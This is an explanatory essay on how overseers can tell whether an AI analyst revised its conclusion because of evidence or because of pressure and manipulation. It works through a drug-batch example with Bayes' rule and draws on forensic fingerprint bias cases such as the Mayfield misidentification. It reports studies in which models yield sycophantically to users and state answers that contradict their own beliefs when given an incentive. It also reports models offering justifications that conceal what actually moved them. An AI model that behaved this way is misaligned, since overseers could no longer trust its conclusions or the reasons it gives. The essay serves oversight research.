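# Telling Warranted Belief Revision from Manipulation in AI Analysts: Lessons from Forensic Science

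## What does it mean for an AI analyst to change its conclusion?

An AI analyst is an AI system, usually a language model, that examines material and reports a conclusion other people rely on. When new material arrives, the analyst may revise its conclusion, and often it should. But language models also revise their conclusions because someone has pressured them, and the new answer can look the same in both cases. The overseer, meaning the person, team or automated check that decides whether to trust the conclusion, then has to work out why it changed. Forensic science has a longer history with this problem in people. Fingerprint examiners also sometimes change their minds for reasons unrelated to the prints.

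Suppose a drug company gives an AI analyst the laboratory records for one batch of medicine. An instrument reading puts an impurity over the permitted limit, and the analyst reports that the batch is probably contaminated. The plant manager then sends a message, and the analyst now concludes that the batch is probably fine. In one version, the message contains a calibration log showing that the instrument was faulty on the day of the test. In the other, the manager writes only that they have long experience and that the product launch depends on the result.

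A human quality department would treat these two messages very differently. Under the FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), nonbinding guidance from the US drug regulator, a laboratory should blame a failed test on analytical error only after an investigation that "clearly establishes a laboratory root cause". The supervisor should confirm that the instruments performed properly, and if reference samples show a malfunction, the laboratory should not use the data it collected in the suspect period. The manager's experience and the launch date are not on the supervisor's list of checks. (Even the log does not show that the batch is clean. It takes away the reason for thinking it contaminated, so the sensible next step is another test.)

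But the overseer may see only the revised answer, which could be word for word the same in both versions. *BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) makes the general point that when relevant evidence and pressure favour the same conclusion, a shift towards it is compatible with both. Asking the analyst for its reasons is of limited help because, as the paper notes, a model can justify an answer by the evidence even when something else helped to produce it. In the second version, for example, the analyst might well write that instrument error is always possible.

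Waiting to find out whether the batch was clean doesn't help much either, because the manager could be right by luck. An analyst that follows good evidence will also sometimes be wrong, so Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, judge a revision by the support available when the model made it. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) contains a related criticism of earlier tests, that counting every departure from the first answer as a surrender can show whether a model yields but not why.

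### What can move the answer

Relevant evidence is the cause everyone hopes for. It is information, like the calibration log, that bears on whether the batch is contaminated.

Pressure is a message that favours a conclusion without adding any such information. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, list assertions of authority, emotional investment and persistent disagreement as typical forms. In their medical example, a user who reasons about how the body absorbs and clears a drug supplies evidence, while a user who writes "As a doctor, you should agree with me" applies pressure. Real messages are not always this easy to classify, since an experienced manager's opinion of a batch they have inspected is some evidence, though much weaker than a log. Pressure can also be very mild. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*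 (2026), simply asking "Are you sure?" led models to change 4–11% of their answers.

The manager could also manipulate the analyst with false or selected information. The manager could forge the log, or send a genuine log that shows the fault but leave out the service record showing that a technician repaired the instrument before the test. The analyst may respond sensibly to what it received and still have been manipulated, because manipulation is a deliberate attempt by the sender to move a conclusion other than by giving a fair picture of the reasons. Whether the analyst's revision fits the information it had is a separate question, so an overseer who checks only the analyst's reasoning will miss the forged log.

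An analyst can be influenced by accidental context, which is material that nobody put there to persuade anyone. For example, the batch records might be in a folder with a draft press release for the launch, which the analyst reads along with everything else.

The last cause is noise, which is variation in conclusions when an analyst examines the same material again in the same way and nothing relevant has changed. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a second run can differ from the first. Guo and Cui ran each of their prompts three times on each of three models, asking for a choice between oppose, uncertain and support. Qwen3-8B gave the same choice all three times in 97.9% of cases and Gemma3-12B in 98.6%, but Llama3.1-8B did so in only 48.6%. When they asked for a probability instead, Llama's three answers typically had a standard deviation of about 11.5 points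 on a 100-point scale. These are small models, and a company would probably use a bigger one for its drug batches. But if its analyst were as inconsistent as Llama3.1-8B, a reversal after the manager's message might have nothing to do with the message.

The causes also mix. A real manager with a real log would very likely mention the launch as well.

### Why evidence and opinion reach a model in the same form

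A language model can draw information from its weights, the numbers that make up the model, and from its context window. Anthropic's lesson *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* calls the information that training left in the weights parametric memory. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the context window to working memory. It holds everything the model can consult while it writes an answer, along with the answer so far. The window includes the operator's standing instructions, user messages, documents, images and the results of any tools the model uses. The largest Claude windows hold a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, so a press release could easily go unnoticed in one.

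The AI analyst receives nearly everything specific to the batch through this window. The laboratory records, the log, the manager's plea and the instruction to go by the evidence all become part of one sequence of tokens. The NCSC, the UK's cyber security agency, says in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that a language model has no inherent distinction between data and instructions and only predicts the next token. *ASIDE* (2025) describes the same problem inside the model. A standard model converts instructions and data into numbers in the same way, and the paper proposes rotating the numbers for the data so that the model can tell the two apart.

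Developers add labels that mark who is speaking, and models respond to them, but the text within a single message may have no such labels. In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) asked 20 models to edit a pasted passage below which the user had typed a stray remark. Every model sometimes worked the remark into the edited text, at rates from 7.7% to 66.7%. One of them turned "I barely slept last night" into part of a technical question. Claude Opus 4.8 made this kind of error in 19% of cases and GPT-5.6-sol in 32%. When the researchers put explicit markers around the pasted passage, those rates fell to 2% and 11.7%. Editing prose is a different task from weighing evidence, so the percentages do not carry over to contaminated batches, but a model can lose track of who wrote what in either task.

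Models are still sensitive to their sources. Shapira and colleagues gave four frontier models factual questions along with a claim that supported a wrong answer, and the models adopted that answer more often when the prompt described the claim's source as more accurate. But the source's accuracy was only asserted in the prompt. In another comparison, either a lookup tool returned the wrong answer to the model or the user merely reported that it had. The user's report had nearly as much effect on most of the models as the tool's output. So a manager who describes a calibration log without attaching it might persuade a model almost as well as one who attaches it.

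### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to move towards a user's stated view further than the evidence justifies. Agreeing with the user is not sycophantic in itself. In an example from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), a user says they believe 18 − 12 = 6 and the model gives the same answer, which is genuine agreement because the answer is right. If the user had said 5 and the model had agreed, that would have been sycophantic.

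Researchers do not all define sycophancy this way. For *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. Of the experts, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they disagreed considerably about which behaviours qualify, especially softened feedback and a deferential tone. The choice of definition affects benchmark results. Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model on one benchmark and the least on another. The definition that best suits an AI analyst, which Ye and colleagues attribute to Atwell and colleagues (2025), compares a model's shift with that of an ideal reasoner following Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Ye and colleagues also treat sycophancy as a pattern in what models produce and assume nothing about intent, so an overseer does not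 need to show that the analyst was trying to please the manager.

Shapira and colleagues go further and doubt that sycophancy is mainly about pleasing the user. They describe it as the ordinary, useful process of updating on new information, but with too much weight given to the user's word. Their results for two Claude models show why counting reversals alone can mislead about which model is the safer analyst. Opus 5 took up the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5, but some of this apparent resistance to pressure seems to be reluctance to revise at all. When a more credible source made the same suggestion, Opus 5 still took it up only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, even though half of the suggestions in the test were correct.

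### A changed belief or a changed report

A person under pressure may give way in public but keep their own opinion, and an AI analyst might do the same. The manager's message might lower the analyst's estimate of how likely the batch of medicine is to be contaminated, or it might change only what the analyst writes back.

"Belief" here means the probability or answer a model gives when someone asks for it plainly, and implies nothing about an inner life. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines a model's belief as its answer when it is under no pressure to deceive, provided its answers to related questions agree. The term seems useful, at least for strong models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 different questions about each of 500 cases in each of three fields, including kidney disease screening. For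 the most capable models, a single number per case, read as a degree of belief, predicted answers the researchers had held back. Plainly stated probabilities were fairly good measures of that number. An overseer can therefore reasonably ask the analyst how likely contamination is and take the figure seriously.

The final answer cannot separate the two kinds of change, and Guo and Cui show why with a simple simulation. Leaving out random error, their model of an analyst is

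judgement = starting view + effect of evidence + γ × pressure

report = judgement + λ × pressure

where γ (gamma) is how far pressure shifts the judgement and λ (lambda) is how much more it shifts the report. One simulated analyst has γ = 0.8 and λ = 0.1; another has γ = 0.1 and λ = 0.8. Pressure moves both reports by 0.9. Someone who sees only the reports can recover the 0.9 but not the split, and to get the split they need a reading of the judgement before the report goes out.

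Experiments on models have found both patterns. Ren and colleagues gave models an incentive to say something false, while trying to avoid prompts that might change the underlying belief. The ten models in their main comparison, all from 2025 or earlier, contradicted their own unpressured answers in 26.6% to 63% of cases. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, found something like the reverse. They had ten AI agents discuss a factual question while three of them repeatedly asserted a false answer, and they questioned the other seven privately after every round. Those seven gave the false answer in private in 51.6% of turns but endorsed it in the discussion in only 19.7%. Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim moved the answers by about the same amount in both cases.

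These results are probably compatible, because an incentive to mislead seems to change what the model reports, while a repeated claim seems to change the answer itself. If so, the manager's message could do some of both, since the launch is an incentive and the long experience lends weight to a claim. The private answer is also an imperfect guide to what the model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a change to a model's context may alter its belief, set it role-playing or give it a reason to mislead, and that an observer will struggle to tell these apart.

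A central point of *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) is that a sincere answer also leaves out how much evidence supports it. Two analysts might both put the chance of contamination at 10%, one after twenty clean tests and the other after two. One new failed test should change the second analyst's estimate more, but a reader can't tell from the 10% figure which analyst is which.

### The fingerprint examiner

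Forensic examiners face the same problem. A latent print is a mark left at a scene by the finger, palm or foot of an unknown person. An exemplar is a print deliberately collected from a known person. The examiner decides whether the two came from the same source, mostly by comparing minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits. *Characterizing missed identifications and errors in latent fingerprint comparisons using eye-tracking data* explains that minutiae in two prints never correspond exactly, because surface, humidity and distortion affect the prints. The decision therefore leaves room for judgement, which other factors can sway.

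Examiners in the United States follow a sequence called ACE-V, for analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification. The test procedure in *Measuring What Latent Fingerprint Examiners Consider Sufficient Information for Individualization Determinations* closely follows the first three steps. During analysis, the examiner sees only the latent print, marks its features and decides whether it has enough detail to be useful. If it does, the exemplar appears beside it for comparison, and the examiner marks where the two correspond and differ. During evaluation, the examiner decides whether the prints come from the same source or different sources, or whether the comparison is inconclusive. For verification, a second examiner checks the conclusion.

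Now suppose a detective tells a fingerprint examiner that the suspect has confessed. The confession may be true and important to the case, but it is not part of the ridge pattern. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* defines contextual bias as occurring when extraneous information like this inappropriately affects an examiner's judgement. Examiners do make mistaken identifications. In the best-known case, the FBI wrongly matched a print from the 2004 Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer. Examiners' decisions also vary. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* uses "repeatability" for whether one examiner reaches the same decision twice on the same prints, and "reproducibility" for whether two examiners agree. It cites earlier work in which examiners changed their decisions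 both with and without biasing information. A court that learns an examiner has changed a conclusion is in much the same position as the overseer of the batch.

The order of events matters in both settings. Under ACE-V, the examiner commits to a reading of the latent print before seeing the exemplar, so a later reading can be compared with it. The overseer of the medicine batch has the same advantage by accident, because the analyst reported contamination before the manager wrote. If the manager's message had been in the folder from the start, the analyst would have read it along with the laboratory records and reported once, that the batch was probably fine, so the overseer would have had no change of conclusion to ask about.

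## When is a change of conclusion warranted?

A change of conclusion is warranted if it fits the strength of the information the analyst received. Bayes' rule gives "fits" an exact meaning. For two competing hypotheses, here that the batch of medicine is contaminated or that it is clean, the rule is

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of the other, so an 80% belief in contamination is odds of 4 to 1. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of information is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and the further the ratio is from 1, the more the belief should change.

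### The batch in numbers

Suppose the analyst is 80% confident that the batch is contaminated when the calibration log shows that the instrument was faulty that day. A contaminated batch would have failed the test even on a working instrument, so the fault would be a coincidence. If the batch is clean, something else caused the failed reading, and a fault is an obvious possibility. Say the instrument is faulty on 5% of days, and faults cause half of the failed readings on clean batches. The logged fault is then ten times more likely if the batch is clean, so the odds of contamination fall from 4:1 to 0.4:1, a probability of about 29%.

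The analyst should therefore change the conclusion from "probably contaminated" to "probably fine", although a 29% chance of contamination is still far too high to release the batch. If a faulty instrument fails every sample, the log removes the reason to count the reading as evidence, and the analyst's estimate returns to the 29% it was before the test.

Now suppose the manager writes only "Are you sure?" Managers might ask this slightly more often when a batch is clean, because they know how the production run went. If they ask about 60% of the clean batches that fail a test and 50% of the contaminated ones, the question is evidence for "clean" by a ratio of 1.2. The odds of contamination fall from 4 to about 3.3, and the belief falls to about 77%. Five such questions would lower it only to 62%, even if each one were new information, which it wouldn't be.

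The launch date is the same whether or not the batch is clean, so its likelihood ratio is exactly 1. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) calls such a signal neutral because it leaves every starting belief unchanged. Pure pressure is neutral in this sense, but real pressure often carries a little information, as the manager's question does.

The standard also applies to stubbornness. An analyst that stayed at 80% after reading the log would be ignoring good evidence.

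Under Bayes' rule, the earlier belief counts once and in full. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how much of their initial preference models kept when an outside source proposed a different answer to an arithmetic problem. On a scale where a Bayesian reasoner scores 1, nine models scored between 0.20 and 0.65, and they kept less when the proposal came from a tool than from a user. With a weight of 0.4 on the earlier belief, the drug analyst's odds of 4 to 1 would shrink to about 1.7 to 1 before the log was considered, and the log would then lower the probability to 15% instead of 29%. If models behave this way outside arithmetic, a message could weaken an analyst's earlier conclusion merely by proposing another one.

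### Someone's word as evidence

The manager's opinion is also evidence, provided the manager is more likely to express it when it is true than when it is false. Suppose the analyst must say which of four impurities, A to D, caused the reading, and it favours A. A chemist who is right 80% of the time says it was B. If it was B, the chemist had an 80% chance of saying so. If it was A, the chemist had a 20% chance of being wrong and, with errors spread evenly over the three wrong answers, about a 6.7% chance of saying B. The chemist's opinion therefore favours B over each of the other impurities, including A, by 12 to 1.

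For a source that is right with probability r, choosing among n answers, Kawada and Kellis's formula reduces to

likelihood ratio = r / (1 − r) × (n − 1)

A source that is right 25% of the time when choosing among four possible answers has a ratio of 1, because it does no better than guessing. With ten possible answers, the same accuracy would give a ratio of 3.

Whether the analyst should switch to B depends on how sure it was of A. If it was 60% sure and had split the rest evenly, it should now be about 65% sure of B. If it was 90% sure, it should still be about 66% sure of A. So an overseer can't call the switch sycophantic merely because the analyst deferred to someone.

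The assumption that errors are evenly spread matters a great deal, however. If 95% of a plant's batches are clean and a manager calls every batch clean, the manager is right 95% of the time, but their word has a ratio of 1 because they would have said the same about a contaminated batch. A launch date gives a manager a reason to do this. So a source's stated accuracy, which swayed the models that Shapira and colleagues tested, doesn't determine the ratio by itself. The overseer also needs to know how often the manager has vouched for bad batches.

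### Repetition

If a second chemist with the same record independently says B, the ratio becomes 12 × 12, or 144. If the second chemist only forwards the first one's opinion, the ratio stays at 12, because the forwarded message would have arrived whichever impurity was to blame. Many real cases lie in between, such as when two chemists reach their opinions separately but use the same faulty reagent.

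Some models treat copies as confirmation. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) gave four models false claims about invented people, supported by news reports from invented outlets. Phi4 accepted 21% of the false claims when given one report and 90% when given three word-for-word copies under different outlets' names. Llama 3.2 went from 6% to 71%. A note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story made no significant difference to either of these small models.

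Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model though no longer a recent one, accepted 64% of the lies after one report and 76% after three copies, a difference that could be due to chance. With the note, it accepted none. Without the note, it accepted every lie when the three reports were worded differently. A manager who asks two colleagues to make the same point in their own words might therefore be more persuasive than one who sends the same message three times.

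People make this mistake too. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) relates it to human studies of correlation neglect (failing to allow for a shared source) and the illusion of consensus. A court would make it by treating a confession and a fingerprint conclusion influenced by that confession as independent evidence.

### Why the outcome doesn't settle it

Even if the log is genuine, the batch could still be contaminated. At 29%, this would happen with about 29 of every 100 such batches. An analyst that gave in to every "Are you sure?" would be right on about 23 of every 100 batches. An overseer who judged analysts by their results would therefore blame the analyst that relied on the log 29 times, even though its evidence was good, and would praise the other 23 times for giving in.

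Shapira and colleagues object to judging by outcomes because it would hold a model responsible for information it could not have used. Their objection still leaves the analyst responsible for information it could have used but didn't. If the service record showing the repair was in the analyst's own folder and the analyst never opened it, trusting the log was careless, but the analyst did nothing wrong if the record was in the manager's desk.

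Outcomes are still useful when there are many of them. If the analyst gives each of several hundred batches a 29% probability of contamination and 60% of them turn out to be contaminated, its likelihood ratios are badly off, even though no single batch could have shown this.

### Selected truths

So far the evidence has reached the analyst unfiltered. Now suppose the plant has a quick screening test that 60% of clean batches and 30% of contaminated ones pass. The manager sends the analyst three passing results. Each one doubles the odds that the batch is clean, so together they multiply the odds by 8, and the analyst's belief in contamination falls from 80% to 33%.

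But the manager ran the test ten times and held back seven failures. A failure has a probability of 0.4 if the batch is clean and 0.7 if it is contaminated, a ratio of about 0.57. Three passes and seven failures together give

2³ × (0.4 / 0.7)⁷ ≈ 0.16

The full record of three passes in ten would have raised the analyst's belief in contamination to 96%, because a contaminated batch produces that many passes on average. Although the manager sent only true results and the analyst updated correctly on them, the manager still manipulated the analyst by leaving out the rest.

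The analyst needed the probability that the manager would show it three passes, and its mistake, if it made one, was to use the probability that a batch passes three tests. A manager willing to keep testing until three passes turn up can show three passes for any batch, so those passes have a likelihood ratio of 1.

Economists have studied how far suspicion protects people who receive selective evidence. Milgrom's 1981 paper describes a "persuasion game" in which a salesman can hide facts about a product but cannot misreport them. If disclosure costs nothing and the buyer can tell when something is missing, the buyer does best to assume that anything missing is very unfavourable. The salesman then does best to disclose everything. This is a reason to number the tests in the batch. If the manager sends results 2, 5 and 9 out of ten, the analyst can count the other seven as failures and arrive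 at 0.16 by itself.

Suspicion works less well when a buyer can't tell whether a seller has more information to show. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman who shows a customer a chart on which one model has a lower lifetime cost. The customer doesn't know whether the salesman has other charts that he isn't showing. An AI analyst that knows only what is in its context window will often be in the same position.

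Language models don't seem especially suspicious either. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), models judging claims could label a statement as literally true but missing important context, and they used that label too little. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the models tested usually accepted unsupported rumours based on selected, truthful fragments, and that a majority vote among agents reading the same fragments did not solve the problem.

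Selected evidence can mislead even when nobody intends it to. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) proved that a Bayesian reasoner who receives examples chosen to fit their current hypothesis, and takes them for a fair sample, becomes more certain without getting closer to the truth. They then asked 557 people to work out a rule for triples of numbers, starting from 2-4-6, with a chatbot supplying further examples. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Of the people who saw random even triples, 29.5% found the rule, and average confidence in their guesses fell by 57 points on a 100-point scale. With the chatbot's default behaviour, only 5.9% found it, and average confidence rose by 5 points. Here the AI system misled the people, but the argument applies equally to an AI analyst whose user supplies the examples.

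### Choosing the test

A persuader may not need to hide anything to change someone's conclusion. The main example in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) is a prosecutor facing a judge who believes that 30% of defendants are guilty and who convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses what investigation to run but must report the result honestly, and the judge knows all this. A perfect investigation would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor gets more convictions from one that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and also for three in seven innocent defendants. This investigation points to guilt in 60% of cases, and the judge convicts in all of them because half of those defendants are guilty.

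The judge makes no error. Her belief rises to 50% in 60% of cases and drops to zero in the rest, which averages out at the original 30%, as Bayes' rule requires. The prosecutor gains only by choosing how her uncertainty is spread across the cases. A later paper, *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), drops the assumption that the persuader must report every result. Under certain conditions, a persuader who can choose the experiments and withhold their results does just as well as one who must report everything, even against someone who knows that results may be withheld.

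A drug company's manager could use the same trick by ordering a test that all clean batches and many contaminated ones pass. An overseer who checked the analyst's arithmetic would find nothing wrong, so they would also have to ask who chose the test and what the alternatives were.

### What counts as manipulation

Whether the prosecutor manipulates the judge depends on which account of manipulation we use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most accounts into three rough groups. Some philosophers think manipulation bypasses the target's reason, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. Others think it is trickery, like Iago's deception of Othello. A third group thinks it is pressure short of coercion, as when a doctor makes clear that they will be upset if the patient refuses a drug.

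The manager's plea about the launch is a fairly pure case of pressure. The omission of the seven failures looks more like trickery, and it is a problem for the idea that manipulation bypasses reason, because the analyst reasoned well. Moti Gorin's account, which the encyclopedia quotes, fits the omission better. It describes manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons" but need not bypass or subvert the target's rationality. The encyclopedia also notes that even accurate information, in advertising for example, might manipulate through the choice of what to present. The prosecutor is a harder case, because the judge knows how the investigation works and receives every result.

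Philosophers also disagree about how much the manipulator's state of mind matters. Suppose the manager sincerely thinks that the seven failures were flukes and leaves them out to avoid confusing the analyst. Claudia Mills requires a manipulator to know that the reasons they offer are bad, so on her view the manager isn't manipulating the analyst. Jason Hanna's test is whether the reasons are in fact bad, and the manager's are. For Michael Klenk, it is enough that the influencer doesn't care whether their method reveals good reasons, and that may be true of the manager.

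An overseer can decide about the batch without settling this dispute, because the seven failures count the same whatever the manager was thinking. The dispute matters more when the overseer decides how far to trust the manager's next message.

### When nobody knows the likelihoods

In practice, nobody knows that a log is ten times likelier if a batch is clean. Shapira and colleagues accept this. They use Bayes' rule as a standard for judging revisions and not as a description of how models think, and they say that in ordinary conversation the quantities it needs are usually unknown. They also decline to give a general rule for how much weight a user's confidence or claimed expertise deserves, because that depends on the system's role and on the stakes. (Some researchers do estimate the quantities in order to measure sycophancy, as Atwell and colleagues did for their BASIL test.)

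Rough figures are often enough, however. Suppose the overseer can say only that the log's ratio is between 3 and 30 and that the ratio of "Are you sure?" is between 1 and 1.5. The analyst's belief in contamination should then be between 12% and 57% after the log, and between 73% and 80% after the question. An analyst whose belief falls to 30% after the question has revised it too much, whichever ratio in that range is correct.

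The overseer can also work backwards, since it is usually easier to reject an absurd ratio than to estimate the right one. A fall from 80% to 30% implies a ratio of about 9, so the overseer can ask whether a manager would be nine times as likely to write "Are you sure?" about a clean batch.

The overseer can also check a revision without using any figures. If a log that shows a fault lowers the analyst's belief in contamination, a log that shows no fault has to raise it (from 80% to 88%, with the figures used earlier). The overseer can give the analyst each version of the log in a separate run. If the belief falls both times, something other than the log's contents is lowering it.

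Asking the analyst how strong it thinks the evidence is would be a weaker check. Kawada and Kellis asked models to check proposed answers to logic problems. On one set of problems, models that correctly rejected an answer still went on to adopt it in 93% to 100% of cases. An analyst could similarly rate the manager's plea as worthless and change its conclusion anyway.

The standard is least helpful when the evidence is of moderate strength. Suppose the manager has inspected the batch and says it looks fine. One overseer might reasonably assign this a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and another a ratio of 5. The belief in contamination should end at 73% with a ratio of 1.5 and 44% with a ratio of 5, so they would disagree about whether "probably fine" was warranted. If the company keeps records, they could settle the disagreement by checking how often this manager has said the same about batches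 that later failed.

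## How does irrelevant information change forensic examiners' conclusions?

Fingerprint examiners seldom learn for certain who left a print, so most of their mistakes go undetected. The Brandon Mayfield case is unusually informative because the print's true source was later identified, and because the FBI examiner had recorded some of what he saw in the print before he had a suspect.

### The Mayfield error

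On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators and asked other countries to help identify them. The FBI searched for one of the prints in a database of millions, and the software returned 20 candidates. An FBI examiner named Green compared them with the print from the bag and decided on 19 March that it was Mayfield's. A second examiner verified the match, and a unit chief agreed. The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May. About two weeks later, the Spanish police announced that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield had spent 14 days in custody when he was released, according to a later follow-up by the US Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General. The FBI formally apologised to him.

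The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*, part of its 2006 report on the case, first describes a real but coincidental resemblance between Mayfield's and Daoud's prints. Of the 15 minutiae Green had charted that the latent print and Mayfield's print seemed to share, ten also matched Daoud's finger in location, direction and the number of ridges in between, so Green had not imagined those ten. Such a close resemblance between two people's prints is very rare, but a database search makes an examiner more likely to encounter one. The software looks for the most similar prints among millions, and if the true source isn't in the database, as Daoud wasn't, it still returns the closest wrong ones. Matching minutiae are therefore weaker evidence when a computer has picked the suspect for having them.

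The other five minutiae matched nothing on Daoud's finger. They were blurred or ambiguous in the latent print, and there is no evidence that Green had noticed any of them before he saw Mayfield's print. After seeing it, he also reinterpreted five of the seven minutiae he had encoded to run the search. He changed the type of four, from ridge ending to split or the reverse, and moved the fifth. All five changes made the latent print look more like Mayfield's. Investigators later compared the seven minutiae with Daoud's finger and found that Green's original reading was right for four of the five he had changed.

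The Inspector General calls this circular reasoning. Green could justifiably use Mayfield's print to interpret a blurred ridge in the latent print only if Mayfield had left the latent print, and that was what Green was trying to find out.

The examiners also relied on tiny details such as pores and dots between the ridges. The unit chief, Wieners, found one pair of dots "very persuasive", but the dots were missing from another impression of the same finger taken on the same day. The examiners counted the details that matched and attributed those that didn't to distortion. The Inspector General quotes a check against this that a European police working group had already proposed. Under it, an examiner who marks a similarity in a blurred area should ask whether they would have taken a difference there just as seriously. Giving an AI analyst both versions of the calibration log is a similar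 check.

### What the examiners knew about Mayfield

When the FBI laboratory identified Mayfield, it didn't know that he was a Muslim or that he had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute, so these facts can't explain the match. The records showed his name and an old arrest, and that the military had once taken his fingerprints. Several members of an international panel that the FBI convened blamed the pressure of a terrorism case. The Inspector General was not convinced, since Green had searched for seven other prints from the same investigation, under the same pressure, without declaring a match. That is a fair argument that pressure alone wasn't enough to cause the identification, though pressure could still have made a difference once an unusually similar print turned up.

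Mayfield's background probably did matter later. By 13 April, when the Spanish police reported that his print did not match, the examiners knew about his client and his religion. Two days later, before finding out why the Spanish disagreed, the FBI said it was "absolutely confident". Wieners admitted that the laboratory might have looked again more sceptically if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American washing-machine advertisements. The Inspector General concluded that the laboratory did not reconsider mainly because the prints were similar and it had faith in its own examiners, but that what it had learned about Mayfield likely contributed. So irrelevant information can also stop an examiner from making a warranted revision.

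The people who checked Green's work all knew his answer. The verifier, John Massey, declined an interview and had left no notes, so the Inspector General could not establish whether that knowledge influenced him. Wieners said it had influenced his own review, because he thought so highly of Green and Massey. The Inspector General gave weight to the agreement of Kenneth Moses, a court-appointed expert who had no reason to defer to FBI colleagues. However, Moses also knew what the FBI had concluded, so his independence did not rule out the influence of that knowledge. He later recalled the point at which his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification".

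### Five experts and a false label

One case can't show whether context changes examiners' conclusions in general. *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) tested this by giving examiners prints from their own past cases with a misleading story attached.

The five participants had 85 years of experience between them. Each had agreed to be tested at an unannounced time within the next 12 months. For each expert, the researchers found a pair of prints that the expert had judged a clear match in casework about five years earlier. Two other experienced examiners, given no context, confirmed that all five pairs matched. A colleague then showed each participant their old pair and said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case. The participants had never seen Mayfield's actual print. They were told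 to ignore the background information and judge only the prints, and they could take as long as they liked and use their normal equipment.

Three of the five now said that the prints definitely did not match, one said there was not enough information to decide, and only one still called them a match.

Five people are too few to estimate precisely how common the effect is. Four out of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. But the changes are unlikely to be noise. A retest cited by Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) found that examiners reach a different conclusion on the same prints about 10% of the time anyway. At that rate, four or more of five experts would change their conclusions about once in 2,000 tries.

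Dror and colleagues also offer a less convincing defense of their small sample. They argue that if they had tested ten times as many experts and none of the extra ones had changed their minds, about 10% would still have proved susceptible. But one would expect about 10% to change their minds even without a misleading story.

### Was the label evidence?

A more serious objection is that the label was informative. Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up* points out that by the time of the experiment, it was widely known that the FBI had been wrong about Mayfield. An examiner who believed the label therefore had excellent evidence that the prints came from different people.

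Suppose an examiner believes the colleague and therefore sees only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the Mayfield prints match after all. If the ridge evidence favours a match by 1,000 to 1, the odds are still about 10 to 1 against it. A good Bayesian would then say "no match", even after reading the ridges perfectly. By the previous section's standard, this revision is warranted, and the colleague manipulated the examiner with a false claim.

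But the researchers had asked the experts only what the prints themselves showed, and the label had no bearing on that. This limit matters in court because a judge or jury hears about the rest of the case separately, and would double-count anything the examiner had already used. The experiment recorded only the experts' conclusions, so it can't show how the label affected them. The label may have changed what they saw, or they may have read the ridges exactly as before and let the story decide the answer, or they may have been reluctant to contradict a famous correction.

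It may also be easier to talk an examiner out of a match than into one. Under the rule the FBI used, a single difference without a valid explanation rules out a match. An examiner who expects a non-match can usually find some difference to point to.

### A more ordinary story

*Why Experts Make Errors* (Dror and Charlton, 2006) reports another experiment, with less dramatic context. In slides posted by the National Academies, a speaker offered it as the answer to anyone who thought that five experts were too few or the Mayfield label too unusual. Supervisors gave six experienced examiners eight pairs of prints each, again from the examiners' own past cases. Half the pairs came with a story that contradicted the examiner's earlier decision, such as that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. The other half came with no story.

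The examiners changed 4 of their 24 decisions when there was a story (17%) and 2 of 24 when there was none (8%). The difference is in the expected direction, but it is only two decisions and could easily be due to chance. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* cites the 17% without the 8%, which makes the experiment look stronger than it is. The examiners did stick to most of their decisions despite a false confession or alibi, which suggests that everyday context has a much smaller effect than the Mayfield label.

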